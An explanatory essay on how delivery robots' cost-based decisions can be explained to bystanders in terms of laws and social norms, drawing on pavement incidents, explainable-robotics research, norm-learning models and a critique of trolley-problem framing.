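# Explaining robot behaviour in human terms, including laws and social norms

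## What a robot computes and what people ask about it

Explaining robot behaviour in human terms means giving the people around a robot an account of its conduct that they can understand and dispute. Engineers describe the same conduct in sensor readings, probabilities and scores. The subject belongs to explainable robotics, a branch of explainable artificial intelligence. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the expert systems of the 1970s, such as MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infectious diseases that could answer specific questions about its decisions. Unlike those programs, a robot takes up physical space, and strangers who never chose to deal with it have to work out what it is doing.

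Delivery robots have made this an everyday matter. Starship Technologies, which started the robot delivery business in Estonia in 2014, now operates in over 80 cities, according to Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*. Most delivery robots steer themselves using cameras, other sensors and GPS, and human supervisors step in only when necessary.

### One stop on a pavement

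In an invented but ordinary case, a delivery robot 0.6 metres wide is rolling along a pavement 1.8 metres wide. Scaffolding ahead narrows the pavement to 1.2 metres for a length of 8 metres, and a woman in a wheelchair 0.7 metres wide is coming through from the far end. The robot and the wheelchair would need 1.3 metres to pass each other. The robot stops in the middle of the pavement, just short of the scaffolding.

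The log for that moment contains estimates of the robot's position (41.3 metres along the block, give or take 0.1) and the width of the gap. It also lists one moving object, 12 metres ahead and closing at 0.9 metres a second, with a probability of 0.91 that it is a wheelchair user, 0.06 that it is someone pushing a pram and 0.03 that it is something else. It then lists three candidate paths.

| Candidate path | Expected delay | Probability of contact | Cost |
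|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on through the gap | 0 s | 0.05 | 50 |
| Stop at the mouth of the gap | 14 s | 0.004 | 18 |
| Reverse 4 m into a driveway and wait | 25 s | 0.002 | 27 |

The last column comes from a cost function, a numerical score that the robot's software is designed to keep low. The cost here is the delay in seconds plus 1,000 times the probability of touching somebody, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of contact adds as much as a one-second delay. The robot's policy is the rule that turns its current estimates into an action, in this case "take the path with the lowest cost". Stopping has the lowest cost, 18, so the robot stops.

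How a robot team divides its work depends greatly on what its score penalises. Singh, Baranwal and colleagues (2020), in *Verbal explanations by collaborating robot teams*, had three robots move objects around a table and chose which robot made each move by adding up penalties and taking the lowest total. In their four-move example, a penalty for switching between robots would give all four moves to one robot, while a penalty for uneven workload would spread them over all three.

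A man walking behind the delivery robot sees it stop, but he can't see the numbers it computes. He asks, "Why has it stopped? Is it allowed to stand there?"

From a few metres away, a delivery robot that is giving way looks much like one that is stuck. The fieldwork in *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) found some robots stalled at pavement ramps and others unable to cross a road because the signal cycle was too short for their speed. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, tested how people interpret a stuck robot. They drove a box resembling a delivery robot around a university campus by remote control and stopped it before a puddle full of leaves, as though its vision system could not classify the obstacle. Passers-by could read what the problem was by bending down to a pair of lenses. In 15.5 hours people helped 29 times, while the study's foot-traffic estimates imply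 that about 13,000 people went past. The researchers interviewed 21 people who noticed the robot and walked on. Nine had not realised that it needed help, and two of those thought its waving flag was a greeting. Another passer-by correctly guessed that somebody was testing the robot and looked around for whoever was in charge.

The second problem with the stop in the example is that the robot blocks the pavement. It is 0.6 metres wide and stands in the middle of a 1.8-metre pavement, which leaves 0.6 metres on either side, and the wheelchair needs 0.7. The woman therefore cannot get past when she comes out of the scaffolding, although the estimate of 14 seconds assumed that she could.

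A robot that has stopped near someone scores well on almost any measure of collision risk, but it can still be in that person's way. In *Lessons From My Standoff With an Autonomous Sidewalk Robot*, Ackerman (2019) describes crossing a four-lane street in Pittsburgh in her power wheelchair and finding a robot motionless on the kerb cut, the ramp she needed to leave the road. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the street, and she forced her chair up the kerb beside it. Girma (2020), a deafblind lawyer, had a robot stop about a foot from her guide dog's nose and stay there.

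### What the score leaves out

A norm is a shared expectation about what one should or should not do. Some norms are laws, which a legislature has enacted and police and courts enforce. Others are social conventions that nobody enacted, such as waiting to enter a narrow passage until the person already in it has come out.

The law answers part of the passer-by's second question, but the answer varies by place. Pennsylvania classes these robots as pedestrians. According to PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, they may use the pavement at up to 12 miles an hour and must yield to every pedestrian and cyclist on it. Toronto has prohibited them from its pavements since 2021, as MyJoyOnline reported in *'We had to get out of the way'*. For the same robot with the same log, the answer would therefore be yes in Philadelphia and no in Toronto. Even in Pennsylvania, it is unclear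 whether a robot has yielded if it gives up its turn but leaves the other party nowhere to go.

Norms also differ from scores when following the norm causes a long delay. Suppose that waiting anywhere outside the gap would have delayed the robot by a full minute. Stopping would then score 64 and reversing 62, and driving towards the wheelchair user would win with the lowest score, 50. Driving would win whenever the delay was longer than 48 seconds, but people who think that a robot ought to yield don't think that the duty ends at that point.

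In *Explaining in Time*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) write norms down explicitly and give each one a priority and a weight. The weights determine how norms of equal priority trade off against each other, but a higher-priority norm always takes precedence over a lower-priority one. Their toy shopping robot has to leave the store with as many objects as it can hold and must not shoplift. The ban on shoplifting has the higher priority, so no quantity of goods can outweigh it. Absolute priority is harder to apply on a pavement, where every movement carries some small chance of contact. A robot forbidden to take any such risk would never leave the depot, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

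### Explanation, justification and kinds of question

An explanation gives the reason a robot acted, in terms of causes, beliefs or goals (a robot's "belief" is whatever its software currently estimates). A justification also names the norm or value that the action upheld. In Ackerman's standoff, Arnold and colleagues report, the robot was designed to wait on that spot until the crossing signal allowed it to go. This fully explains the stop but doesn't justify it, since no norm permits a machine to block the only ramp while a person sits in traffic. Usage varies, however. Wallkötter and colleagues use "justification" for any account of an agent's reasoning, and Arnold and colleagues point out that an account can cite norms purely to describe what drove the action, not to excuse it.

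Different questions draw on different records. Here are four that people might put to the delivery robot, with answers it could truthfully give.

| Question | Kind | Answer | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | What | Waiting for a wheelchair user to come through the gap. | Detected object, chosen path |
| Why has it stopped? | Why | Someone is coming, the gap is too narrow for both, and driving in risked hitting her. | Costs of stopping and of driving on |
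| Why didn't it back into the driveway? | Why not | That would have taken 11 seconds longer, and the score ignores whether she has room to pass. | Costs of stopping and of reversing |
| Is it allowed to stand there? | Permission | In Pennsylvania it may use the pavement, but it must yield to pedestrians. | The law; nothing in the log |

Explaining why a robot did not take another path requires the scores it computed for the paths it rejected. A log that records only the chosen path cannot supply that explanation, however fluently the robot speaks.

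When people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened rather than something else, but leave the alternative unstated. Arnold and colleagues take this point from Tim Miller's review of social science research on explanation. The man stuck behind the robot wants to know why it stopped rather than drove on, so the relevant comparison is 18 against 50. The woman in front of it may ask in the same words but mean why it stopped rather than backed off, which compares 18 against 27. She would find an answer to his question irrelevant or insolent.

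*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who had watched videos or read reports of household robots at work. The largest share, 21.4%, concerned details of what the robot had done. Why-questions made up 9.8%, and 28% of those spelled out an alternative. Participants also rated how important it was that a robot could answer each question. They rated questions about potential problems highest, at 4.01 on a five-point scale. One such question was what happens if the robot drops a piece of clothing. Why-questions ranked second from bottom at 3.58, although the field has worked mainly on them.

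The gap is under half a point, though, and the participants were rating their own questions about household chores such as laundry. None of the study's twelve main categories concerns permission. That makes sense for a household robot, whose owner has already let it in, but it makes the figures less useful to a company whose robots meet strangers. Among people with little experience of robots, 23.3% of questions were about plain details of what the robot did, compared with 15.7% among the more experienced. This finding probably applies better to robots that meet strangers, because most people on a pavement are novices.

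### Two directions of translation

Before a robot is deployed, people have to translate human norms into a form it can compute. While it acts and afterwards, its behaviour has to be explained in human terms.

An engineer could fix the delivery robot by turning the norm into a rule that adds a penalty of 30 for any position that leaves a person less than 0.9 metres to pass. The total penalty is then 48 for stopping at the gap, 80 for driving on and still 27 for reversing, so the robot backs into the driveway. If the added penalty were 5, stopping would total 23, less than the 27 for reversing, and the robot would stay in her way. The size of the penalty and the 0.9 metres are judgements about how many minutes of one person's time another person's passage is worth. They can't be read from a sensor, and whoever sets them is making social policy on a small scale.

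Explaining a robot's behaviour in human terms requires finding out what the observer doesn't know. *Understandable Robots* (Kumar, 2021), a doctoral research proposal, uses a model by Hellström and Bensch in which a robot should communicate when its state differs from the state a person attributes to it. For instance, if a robot stops for an obstacle on the floor while a bystander assumes it will keep moving, a flashing red light corrects the assumption. On the pavement, scaffolding may hide the wheelchair from the man behind the robot, and the robot could tell him about it in one sentence.

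A truthful explanation of a robot's behaviour can cite only what went into its computation. Before the repair, "stopped to avoid a collision" was a true explanation of the delivery robot's behaviour, but "making room for you" would have been false because room was not part of its calculations. Arnold and colleagues call explanations that cite norms "crass and manipulative" when those norms do not guide the system.

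### Who is asking

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft engineering standard on transparency that sorts audiences into five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The standard does not list injured people, police officers or legislators separately, though all three have had questions about delivery robots.

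The user here is the customer waiting for dinner, who mostly wants to know when it will come and may ask why it is late. The draft standard discusses "why did you do that?" and what-if questions in relation to users. Its levels for bystanders offer less, starting with a requirement that the machine be recognisable as a machine and going on to warnings and notices about recorded data. Yet bystanders, whom researchers also call "incidentally co-present persons" (*Walking with Robots*, 2026), are the people who have to step around the robot.

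People who are injured or nearly injured by a robot ask about its motive. In September 2025 a delivery robot and a mobility scooter collided in West Hollywood. The scooter's rider, Mark Chaney-Gay, has cerebral palsy. "The way that it moved just seemed really intentional," he said in Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025). The operator, Serve Robotics, gave a causal explanation in CBS News' *West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy voices concerns after collision*. It said that a system meant to predict where pedestrians are going and give way to them had instead put the robot in his path, and that the robot then came to a full stop, its "fail safe state". Serve expressed regret and admitted that the robot fell short of the company's own norm. It did not say what the system had predicted he would do, which would tell him why the robot kept turning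 up in front of him.

Police officers need to know who has to move when a person blocks a robot. In October 2026 officers in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor who stood in front of an Uber Eats robot in protest and refused to step aside, as Hunt (2026) reported in *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months*. "I was under the impression that I had more rights than the robot did," she said, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*. State law requires the robot to yield to her, but it also classifies the robot as a pedestrian. Marvin was cited for disorderly conduct and intends to contest the citation. The only relevant fact in the robot's log is that it was there and waiting.

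An accident investigator mainly needs the log, translated as little as possible. Winfield and colleagues want a recorder, modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder, that captures events before and during the accident and, ideally, the robot's internal decision process. An investigator, unlike the man on the pavement, would ask whether 0.05 was a sound estimate of the chance of contact.

Legislators care about the whole fleet. Pennsylvania's passed their delivery-robot law in 2020, largely on party lines. In Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*, cycling advocates objected that 12 miles an hour is three or four times walking pace and that towns had no say. City officials now meeting to compare policies consider data-sharing a high priority, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*.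 The manager of Santa Monica's programme, which has 50 to 100 robots on the pavements, told Next City that complaints about brusque treatment are infrequent. Complaint counts leave out people who were treated brusquely but didn't complain. The robots' logs could show how often a robot stopped with less than a wheelchair's width beside it, if they recorded that width.

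## The case for human terms, and the case against

Recording the width of the space beside a stopped robot takes its operator some engineering time, and building a robot that can explain a stop by referring to that width takes more. The usual argument for making the effort has five steps, beginning with trust.

1. People gain a great deal by cooperating, and they can't cooperate without trust.
2. Norms, including laws, make it reasonable to trust strangers.
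3. A robot that acts among strangers must therefore follow their norms.
4. The strangers must be able to tell that it follows them.
5. Where its behaviour leaves them in doubt, somebody must be able to give them the robot's reasons in terms of those norms.

### From trust to norms

In *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, Kuipers (2018) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects well of someone else's intentions or behaviour. He treats trust as the foundation of morality, where most people would put morality first. He argues that a society gains resources when its members cooperate, that they can cooperate only if they trust each other, and that it uses norms to keep them trustworthy. His plainest example is driving on the right. Until the early twentieth century, drivers could use any part of the road, so everyone had to go slowly, and there were still jams and accidents.

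The prisoner's dilemma shows what happens without trust. Two prisoners must each decide, separately, whether to testify against the other. If both stay silent, they get one year each, and if both testify, they get three each. If only one testifies, he goes free and his partner gets four. Whatever the partner does, testifying shortens a prisoner's sentence by a year (none instead of one, or three instead of four). Two prisoners who each minimise their own sentence therefore serve six years between them, when they could have served two by staying silent.

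A robot that optimises only its own score is in much the same position. The delivery robot's score leaves out the time that the woman in the wheelchair loses. An engineer could add her time, and everyone else's interests too. Kuipers agrees that this is possible in principle, but thinks such scores are hard to write and need too much knowledge and computation for real decisions. A norm such as "let the person already in the passage come out first" takes less of both to apply, and the other person also knows it.

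In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle says that norms provide guidance about what to do, predictions of what will happen, and coordination over who does what. A hidden cost function that makes a robot considerate provides only the guidance, because prediction and coordination depend on knowledge that people and the robot share.

The fact that norms sustain trust is a weaker argument for making robots follow them than it seems, because some norms are bad or out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses training robots on texts that exemplify a society's norms, such as children's stories. Stories from even ten years ago may reflect parenting norms that people have since dropped, and a robot that is slow to discard those norms may help to keep them alive. Researchers also lack a solid computational model of how people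 represent, activate and learn norms, according to *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019), which agrees that robots must conform to them. In the Robohub article, Malle answers that a robot with a limited role needs only the norms of that role, so a care robot can learn the norms of a retirement home without knowing those of a kindergarten. This helps less with a delivery robot, because nearly everybody uses the pavement.

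### Why compliance has to be visible

Following a norm does little to build trust if nobody sees it, because trust depends on what people expect of each other. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) modelled how members of a group form those expectations. They distinguish important rules, such as speed limits, where one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, from "silly" rules, such as dress codes, where it directly benefits nobody.

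Silly rules can matter a lot to the people who follow them. Men of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, make arrows up to 1.7 metres long and use only dark feathers. In one season, they used nine of the 402 arrows they carried on nine foraging trips. One man makes his arrows 2.3 metres long with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

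Everyone in the model already knows the rules. What they don't know is how many of their fellow members will stand up for them. Each round goes like this:

1. Every member decides whether to stay in the group or to leave for good, with a payoff of zero from then on.
2. Those who stay meet in random pairs, and the model draws a rule to govern each meeting. The probability that the rule is silly is called its density, d.
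3. Some members are punishers, who always punish violations. They pay a small cost to signal this, and their partners see the signal.
4. Chance makes one of the pair the potential victim and the other the bystander. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it if not.
5. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if he doesn't. Under a silly rule the victim gains and loses nothing.

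Leaving aside the loss from signalling, members benefit from belonging to a group only if more than half of its members are punishers. A member estimates the share of punishers as α/(α + β), where α is the number of punishers met so far and β the number of non-punishers, each added to a starting value that reflects prior belief. Silly meetings are additional to important ones, so at a density of 0.9 a member has nine silly meetings for every important one.

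Suppose a member starts with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8, which gives an estimate of 0.6 that carries very little weight. Without silly rules, a single meeting with a non-punisher lowers the estimate to 1.2/3, or 0.4, and leaving starts to look sensible. With silly rules at a density of 0.9, the same member might meet six punishers and four non-punishers in the time it takes to have one important meeting. The estimate would then be 7.2/12, which is 0.6 again but with six times the weight.

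The researchers simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members in three situations.

| Situation | True share of punishers | Starting values (α : β) | Effect of more silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 0.6 | 30 : 20 | Groups shrank and collapsed more often as signalling became dearer |
| Confidence shaken for no good reason | 0.6 | 1.2 : 0.8 | With cheap signalling, more groups survived; at density 0.9 about 75% lasted 250 time steps, with 50 members on average |
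| Enforcement really has declined | 0.4 | 1.2 : 0.8 | With cheap signalling, groups collapsed sooner, which spared their members further losses |

Silly rules help only if the signalling cost of upholding them is very low. When that cost was 0.02, dense groups collapsed quickly even in the stable case. At density 0.9, a punisher loses 0.20 to signalling for each important meeting but can expect to gain only 0.10 from it (0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4), where 0.5 is the chance of being the victim).

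In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) tried the idea on agents that had to learn everything from scratch. The agents collected berries in a grid world. One of the 24 kinds was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it cut the reward for each further berry from 4 to 1. In some runs, eating that berry also marked the eater in a colour that the others could see. An agent that hit a marked eater with a "punishing beam" made a net gain of 15 points and the target lost 35, while an agent that hit an unmarked one lost 20. The taboo on the poisonous berry helped agents to avoid it. When the researchers added a second taboo on a harmless berry, agents got more practice, so they learned to punish and comply faster and more stably, and they did better in the middle stages of learning.

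Neither study includes a robot among people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open whether large numbers of machines that ignore silly rules, such as self-driving cars on a motorway, would weaken a human group as a lower density of such rules does. In their model, members learn from bystanders' readiness to punish. A robot that yields because its software always yields is no evidence of that readiness, so the model supports robot compliance less directly. The robot's behaviour is still evidence of how other robots with the same software will behave. Kuipers expects this to build trust quickly among self-driving cars that share one body of ethical knowledge, since each car's conduct shows what to expect from the rest. By the same reasoning, a robot that parks on a kerb ramp is evidence that others with its software may do the same.

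### From following norms to giving reasons

None of this yet requires a robot to explain anything, since people trust lifts without explanations. But norms have exceptions, and from outside an exception looks just like a violation. *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) describes a man driving a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. He speeds, runs red lights and even drives on the pavement. Afterwards he explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger and that this mattered more than traffic law. Without his reasons, an onlooker couldn't tell him from a reckless driver.

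Langley defines three abilities. A system has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request. It has normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible. It has justified agency if it follows those norms and also explains its activities in terms of them. He hypothesizes that a system with the first two abilities will have the third without any extra mechanisms, though he stresses that this doesn't follow from the definitions. To test the hypothesis, he proposes adding the first two abilities separately to an existing system, then merging the two versions and checking whether the result gives acceptable answers to questions about norms.

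The repaired delivery robot shows where the hypothesis could fail. With the penalty for blocking the way included, stopping has a total penalty of 48 and reversing 27, so the robot reverses and follows the norm. If its log records only the totals, the robot can explain that reversing had the lowest total, but not that it was making room for the woman, because nothing in the log connects any part of the 48 with room to pass. Splitting the 48 into 18 for delay and risk and 30 for blocking the way makes that connection. The split also shows that the norm changed the robot's choice, since without the 30 it would have stayed where it was.

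The hypothesis is therefore plausible for robots whose designers write each norm as a separate, labelled term, but doubtful for a robot that has learned courteous driving from thousands of examples. Langley would not count the latter as explainable, since he rejects both opaque learned policies and plausible reasons that a system makes up after acting.

Bertram Malle and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz ask for more. Their paper *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014) divides moral competence into four parts: a system of norms with the language to communicate about them, moral cognition and affect, moral decision-making and action, and moral communication. In a later chapter, *Learning How to Behave*, they write that an agent needs this language chiefly to judge other people's violations and to explain its own, whether by justifying them, apologising or saying it intends to do better. Before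 its repair, the delivery robot had no justification for blocking the woman's way, so it could only apologise and say it intended to do better.

### Do machines have reasons to give?

Some philosophers writing about autonomous weapons deny that a machine can act for reasons. They argue that treating something as a reason requires an attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of acting, and that machines have no attitudes. They compare a weapon that always obeys the laws of war to a sociopathic soldier who obeys them without caring about anyone. They consider this inability to act for reasons a serious objection to such weapons but accept that better results could outweigh it. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, likewise find it plausible that robots will lack many capacities, including empathy, that people need to make moral decisions.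 If these philosophers are right, it seems false to say that the delivery robot stopped because a woman was coming through, since nothing about her mattered to it.

*Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two senses of acting intentionally, which suggests a reply. In the demanding sense, acting intentionally takes understanding and perhaps consciousness, which a robot vacuum cleaner surely lacks. In the weaker sense, people may ascribe beliefs and desires to something whenever this helps to explain what it does. The weaker sense is enough for explaining a robot. "It stopped because she was coming through" then means that the software detected her and that the robot would have driven on if the gap had been empty. An engineer can check this by running the software again without her.

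The objection still holds where responsibility is at stake. Cave and colleagues note that many philosophers think intentions in the weak sense can't ground responsibilities or rights. Kuipers holds that robots can follow norms without being true moral agents, and that for now only the people behind a robot care whether society shuts it out. So a robot's "I'm sorry" expresses no regret, and its promise to do better is only as reliable as the company's willingness to change the software. After the West Hollywood collision, Serve Robotics rightly expressed regret in its own name rather than the robot's.

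### Do people meet the same standard?

People are poor at explaining themselves too. They often give reasons that don't match how they decided, and much of what they call intuition is opaque even to them. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence of this and worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument to two premises, that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker, and that if so, demanding more transparency from it is a mistake.

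Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, points out that judges, recruiters and doctors don't have to explain every decision. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose work Young describes, think that algorithms trouble people more than human decision-makers do because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

Hill disputes the second premise. He argues that human opacity is stable, similar from person to person, and fairly safe, because human minds evolved slowly in similar environments. He adds that AI systems differ widely, change fast and may fail in ways that no person would, and that plausible reasons offered afterwards could disguise the failure. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard for algorithms in certain situations.

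Hill's examples include an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, but his point also applies to robots on a pavement. A robot may get stuck at a puddle of leaves because it can't classify it, as in the failure Yu and colleagues staged, but no pedestrian would. Hill's appeal to uniformity is weaker, because robots in one fleet run the same software and so resemble each other more than any two pedestrians do, at least until the next update.

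A more practical reply to the double-standard argument is that a robot with some extra storage can record the paths it considered and the score it gave each one, which a person can't do. Asking this of the robot alone is no more unfair than requiring flight recorders in aircraft but not on bicycles. The double-standard argument does succeed against anyone who demands a complete account of a robot's inner workings before allowing its use. A pedestrian who blocks the way need only say "sorry, someone's coming through", and a robot that can truthfully say the same has met the ordinary standard.

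### Testing instead of explaining

The philosophers Alex John London and Scott Robbins hold that tested performance matters more than explanation. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Similarly, pedestrians should prefer a fleet of robots that touches someone twice in every 100,000 kilometres and can't explain anything to one that does so five times and explains each contact fluently.

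Much of this is right. Kuipers himself thinks that a self-driving car earns trust mainly through its driving, by obeying traffic law, signalling its intentions, taking turns and deferring to others when it should. But a test measures only what somebody thought to count. The unrepaired delivery robot would score well on contact and delay. Comparing stopping with reversing revealed its fault, by showing that the score did not count the room left beside the robot.

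Once testers know to count blocked passages, they can do so, but it takes a long time. If a robot blocks nobody in n independent encounters, they can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it blocks fewer than one wheelchair user in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Fifty robots that each meet one wheelchair user a day would take 60 days, and a software update that changed their behaviour would restart the count.

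A failure rate also gives the woman at the scaffolding nothing specific to object to. She can object to a score that ignores whether she has room to pass, and the company can change it. If the company tells her only that its robots block one person in 1,000, she knows she was unlucky but not whether the same robot will block her tomorrow.

### An answer for every act, or an answer on request

The argument from trust doesn't require a robot to explain every act. A robot that replans ten times a second makes 36,000 choices an hour, and almost none of them appear to break a law or norm. Langley would have robots give reasons only when asked. Kuipers places explanation, along with reflection on outcomes, on a slower timescale than the quick responses that steer a robot. He also values explanation for more than reassurance, because someone who hears a bad reason can correct whoever gave it, and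 enough such exchanges can change a society's norms. Hearing a robot's reasons is one way for people to notice that it is following a norm they have abandoned.

A robot that explains itself only on request still has to prepare before anyone asks. Langley lists four tasks: the agent must generate and evaluate alternatives as it decides, store them with its reasons, retrieve the ones relevant to a question, and communicate them in no more detail than the question needs. Because nobody knows in advance which stop a passer-by will ask about, the robot has to store its reasons for every stop, even if it rarely has to explain one. The passer-by also needs a way to ask. A phone number on the robot's side would be enough if the person who answers can read the log.

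An answer given on request doesn't help someone who has no time to ask. Ackerman, caught in the road in Pittsburgh, needed the robot on her ramp to move, or at least to show at once whether it would.

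## Why trolley cases are the wrong question to put to a robot

People mostly want to know about a delivery robot's ordinary stops and turns. Public debate about robot ethics has focused on a much rarer event, in which a self-driving car can't avoid killing someone and has to choose whom. It is modelled on the trolley case, a thought experiment in which an agent must choose which people come to harm, and the outcome of each choice is certain.

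### The switch and the bridge

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley case in 1967. The brakes of a trolley, or tram, fail, and its driver can either stay on the track and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later discussed two variants. In one, a bystander can divert the trolley with a switch. In the other, set on a bridge, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man into its path. In both, acting kills one person and saves five. Yet *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* cites a survey in which 89% of respondents would use the switch and only 12% would push the man.

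Philosophers use such pairs to find out which features of an act make it right or wrong. Foot compared her driver with a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) sets out her explanation of why people accept the first and not the second. On her account, the driver must break a duty not to kill whatever he does, so he may kill one person rather than five. The surgeon would break that duty to fulfil a weaker one, the duty to give aid. Other variants isolate other features. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes one in which the bystander pulls a switch to drop the man through a trap door instead of pushing him. If people accept the trap door but not the push, they may be troubled by touching the victim or standing close to him.

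### From trolleys to cars

In 1996 the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance whose makers had to decide in advance whether it should run over pedestrians to get dying patients to hospital faster. Newspapers began comparing self-driving cars to the trolley problem around 2015, according to Nyholm (2023) in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. Much of the coverage followed the work of Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan. In one of their cases, a car can carry on and kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. They found that people want other people's cars to minimise total harm but want their own car to protect its passengers.

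The same team then built the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors cartoon scenes of unavoidable crashes. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, each participant answered thirteen dilemmas, choosing each time whether to stay on course or swerve. The scenes varied the age, sex, fitness and social status of those at risk, whether they were people or animals, and whether the pedestrians had obeyed the signal. Millions of people took part. Their answers differed between countries, for instance on whether to spare the young before the old and whether people who broke traffic laws had a weaker claim to be spared.

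The team argued that running such surveys may even be a duty. If self-driving cars turn out to be much safer than human drivers, lives depend on the public's willingness to use them, and people may refuse cars that crash in ways they find wrong. In 2017 some of the team and other researchers proposed combining the answers, like votes, to decide how cars should behave. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) describes how machine-learning researchers also use dilemmas as benchmarks for how "ethical" an algorithm is. The philosopher John Harris objects that gut reactions to cartoons are no basis for decisions about life and death, which call for slow legal and moral deliberation.

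Asking the question in public also has drawbacks. At the 2016 Paris motor show, an interviewer asked Mercedes representative Christoph von Hugo how the company's cars would handle such accidents. He said they would always put their owners first. *Business Insider* ran the headline "Why Mercedes Plans to Let Its Self-Driving Cars Kill Pedestrians in Dicey Situations".

### What the cases assume

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, uses the legal scholar Barbara Fried's list of the assumptions built into trolley cases and argues that none of them fits a self-driving car. None of them fits the delivery robot at the scaffolding either.

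| A trolley case assumes | The delivery robot has |
|---|---|
| Certain outcomes | A 0.05 chance of contact if it drives on and 0.004 if it stops |
| One decision | Perhaps ten decisions a second, each of which changes the next |
| Identified victims | An object that is a wheelchair user with probability 0.91 |
| An individual moral agent | Software that a company wrote and installed on a whole fleet |

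Critics of trolley cases most often attack the assumption of certainty. The Moral Machine's makers acknowledged that their cars recognised every character and predicted every death with 100% certainty. Goodall gives a more realistic example of a car deciding whether to change lanes. The car is 90% confident that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, estimates a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and is 98% certain that its blind spot is clear. The chance that somebody runs out is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, against a 2% chance of another vehicle in the blind spot. If each of these would end in a collision, changing lanes is better unless hitting the other vehicle would be more than 31.5 times as bad as hitting the pedestrian, and the sensors can't determine how much worse one collision would be than the other.

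This difference alone doesn't rule out the trolley case. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that anyone can write a case in which the switch has only an 80% chance of working. A case can also include legal liability, which philosophy teachers usually tell their students to ignore.

The assumption that a single agent makes a single decision is harder to fix. A bystander at a switch acts once, but a company that writes a rule applies it to every encounter its robots will have, and nobody can yet name the victims, if there are any. The bystander also has a lifetime of common sense, which a machine lacks. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a problem called Cake or Death, in which an agent is unsure whether the ethical thing is to kill people or to bake them a cake. People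 can answer that without a moral theory, but somebody has to supply the machine's answer.

The people on the tracks are also equally innocent. Kamm and another philosopher, Antti Kauppinen, note that on a real road one party may have caused the danger by behaving recklessly, and that it can then seem fair for that party to bear more of the risk.

### A robot's choice, step by step

Roff's own account of how a vehicle chooses starts from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of an agent that must keep acting although it can't see everything that matters. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on how that state came about.

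1. The designer lists the possible states of the world and the actions open to the machine.
2. For each state and action, the model gives the probability of every state that could come next.
3. The machine never sees the state itself. It receives observations from sensors, which make errors at some estimated rate.
4. It holds a belief, meaning a probability for each state. After every observation it multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of getting that observation in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
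5. Each action in each state earns a reward or incurs a cost.
6. A policy assigns an action to every belief. The best policy has the highest expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The belief summarises everything the machine has observed, so it doesn't have to store each past reading.

Suppose that netting now hides the inside of the scaffolding, and the delivery robot starts with a 0.10 probability that somebody is coming through. Its camera detects movement 80% of the time when a person is there, and 10% of the time when nobody is, because the netting flaps. When the camera detects movement, the robot's belief that someone is coming rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or about 0.47.

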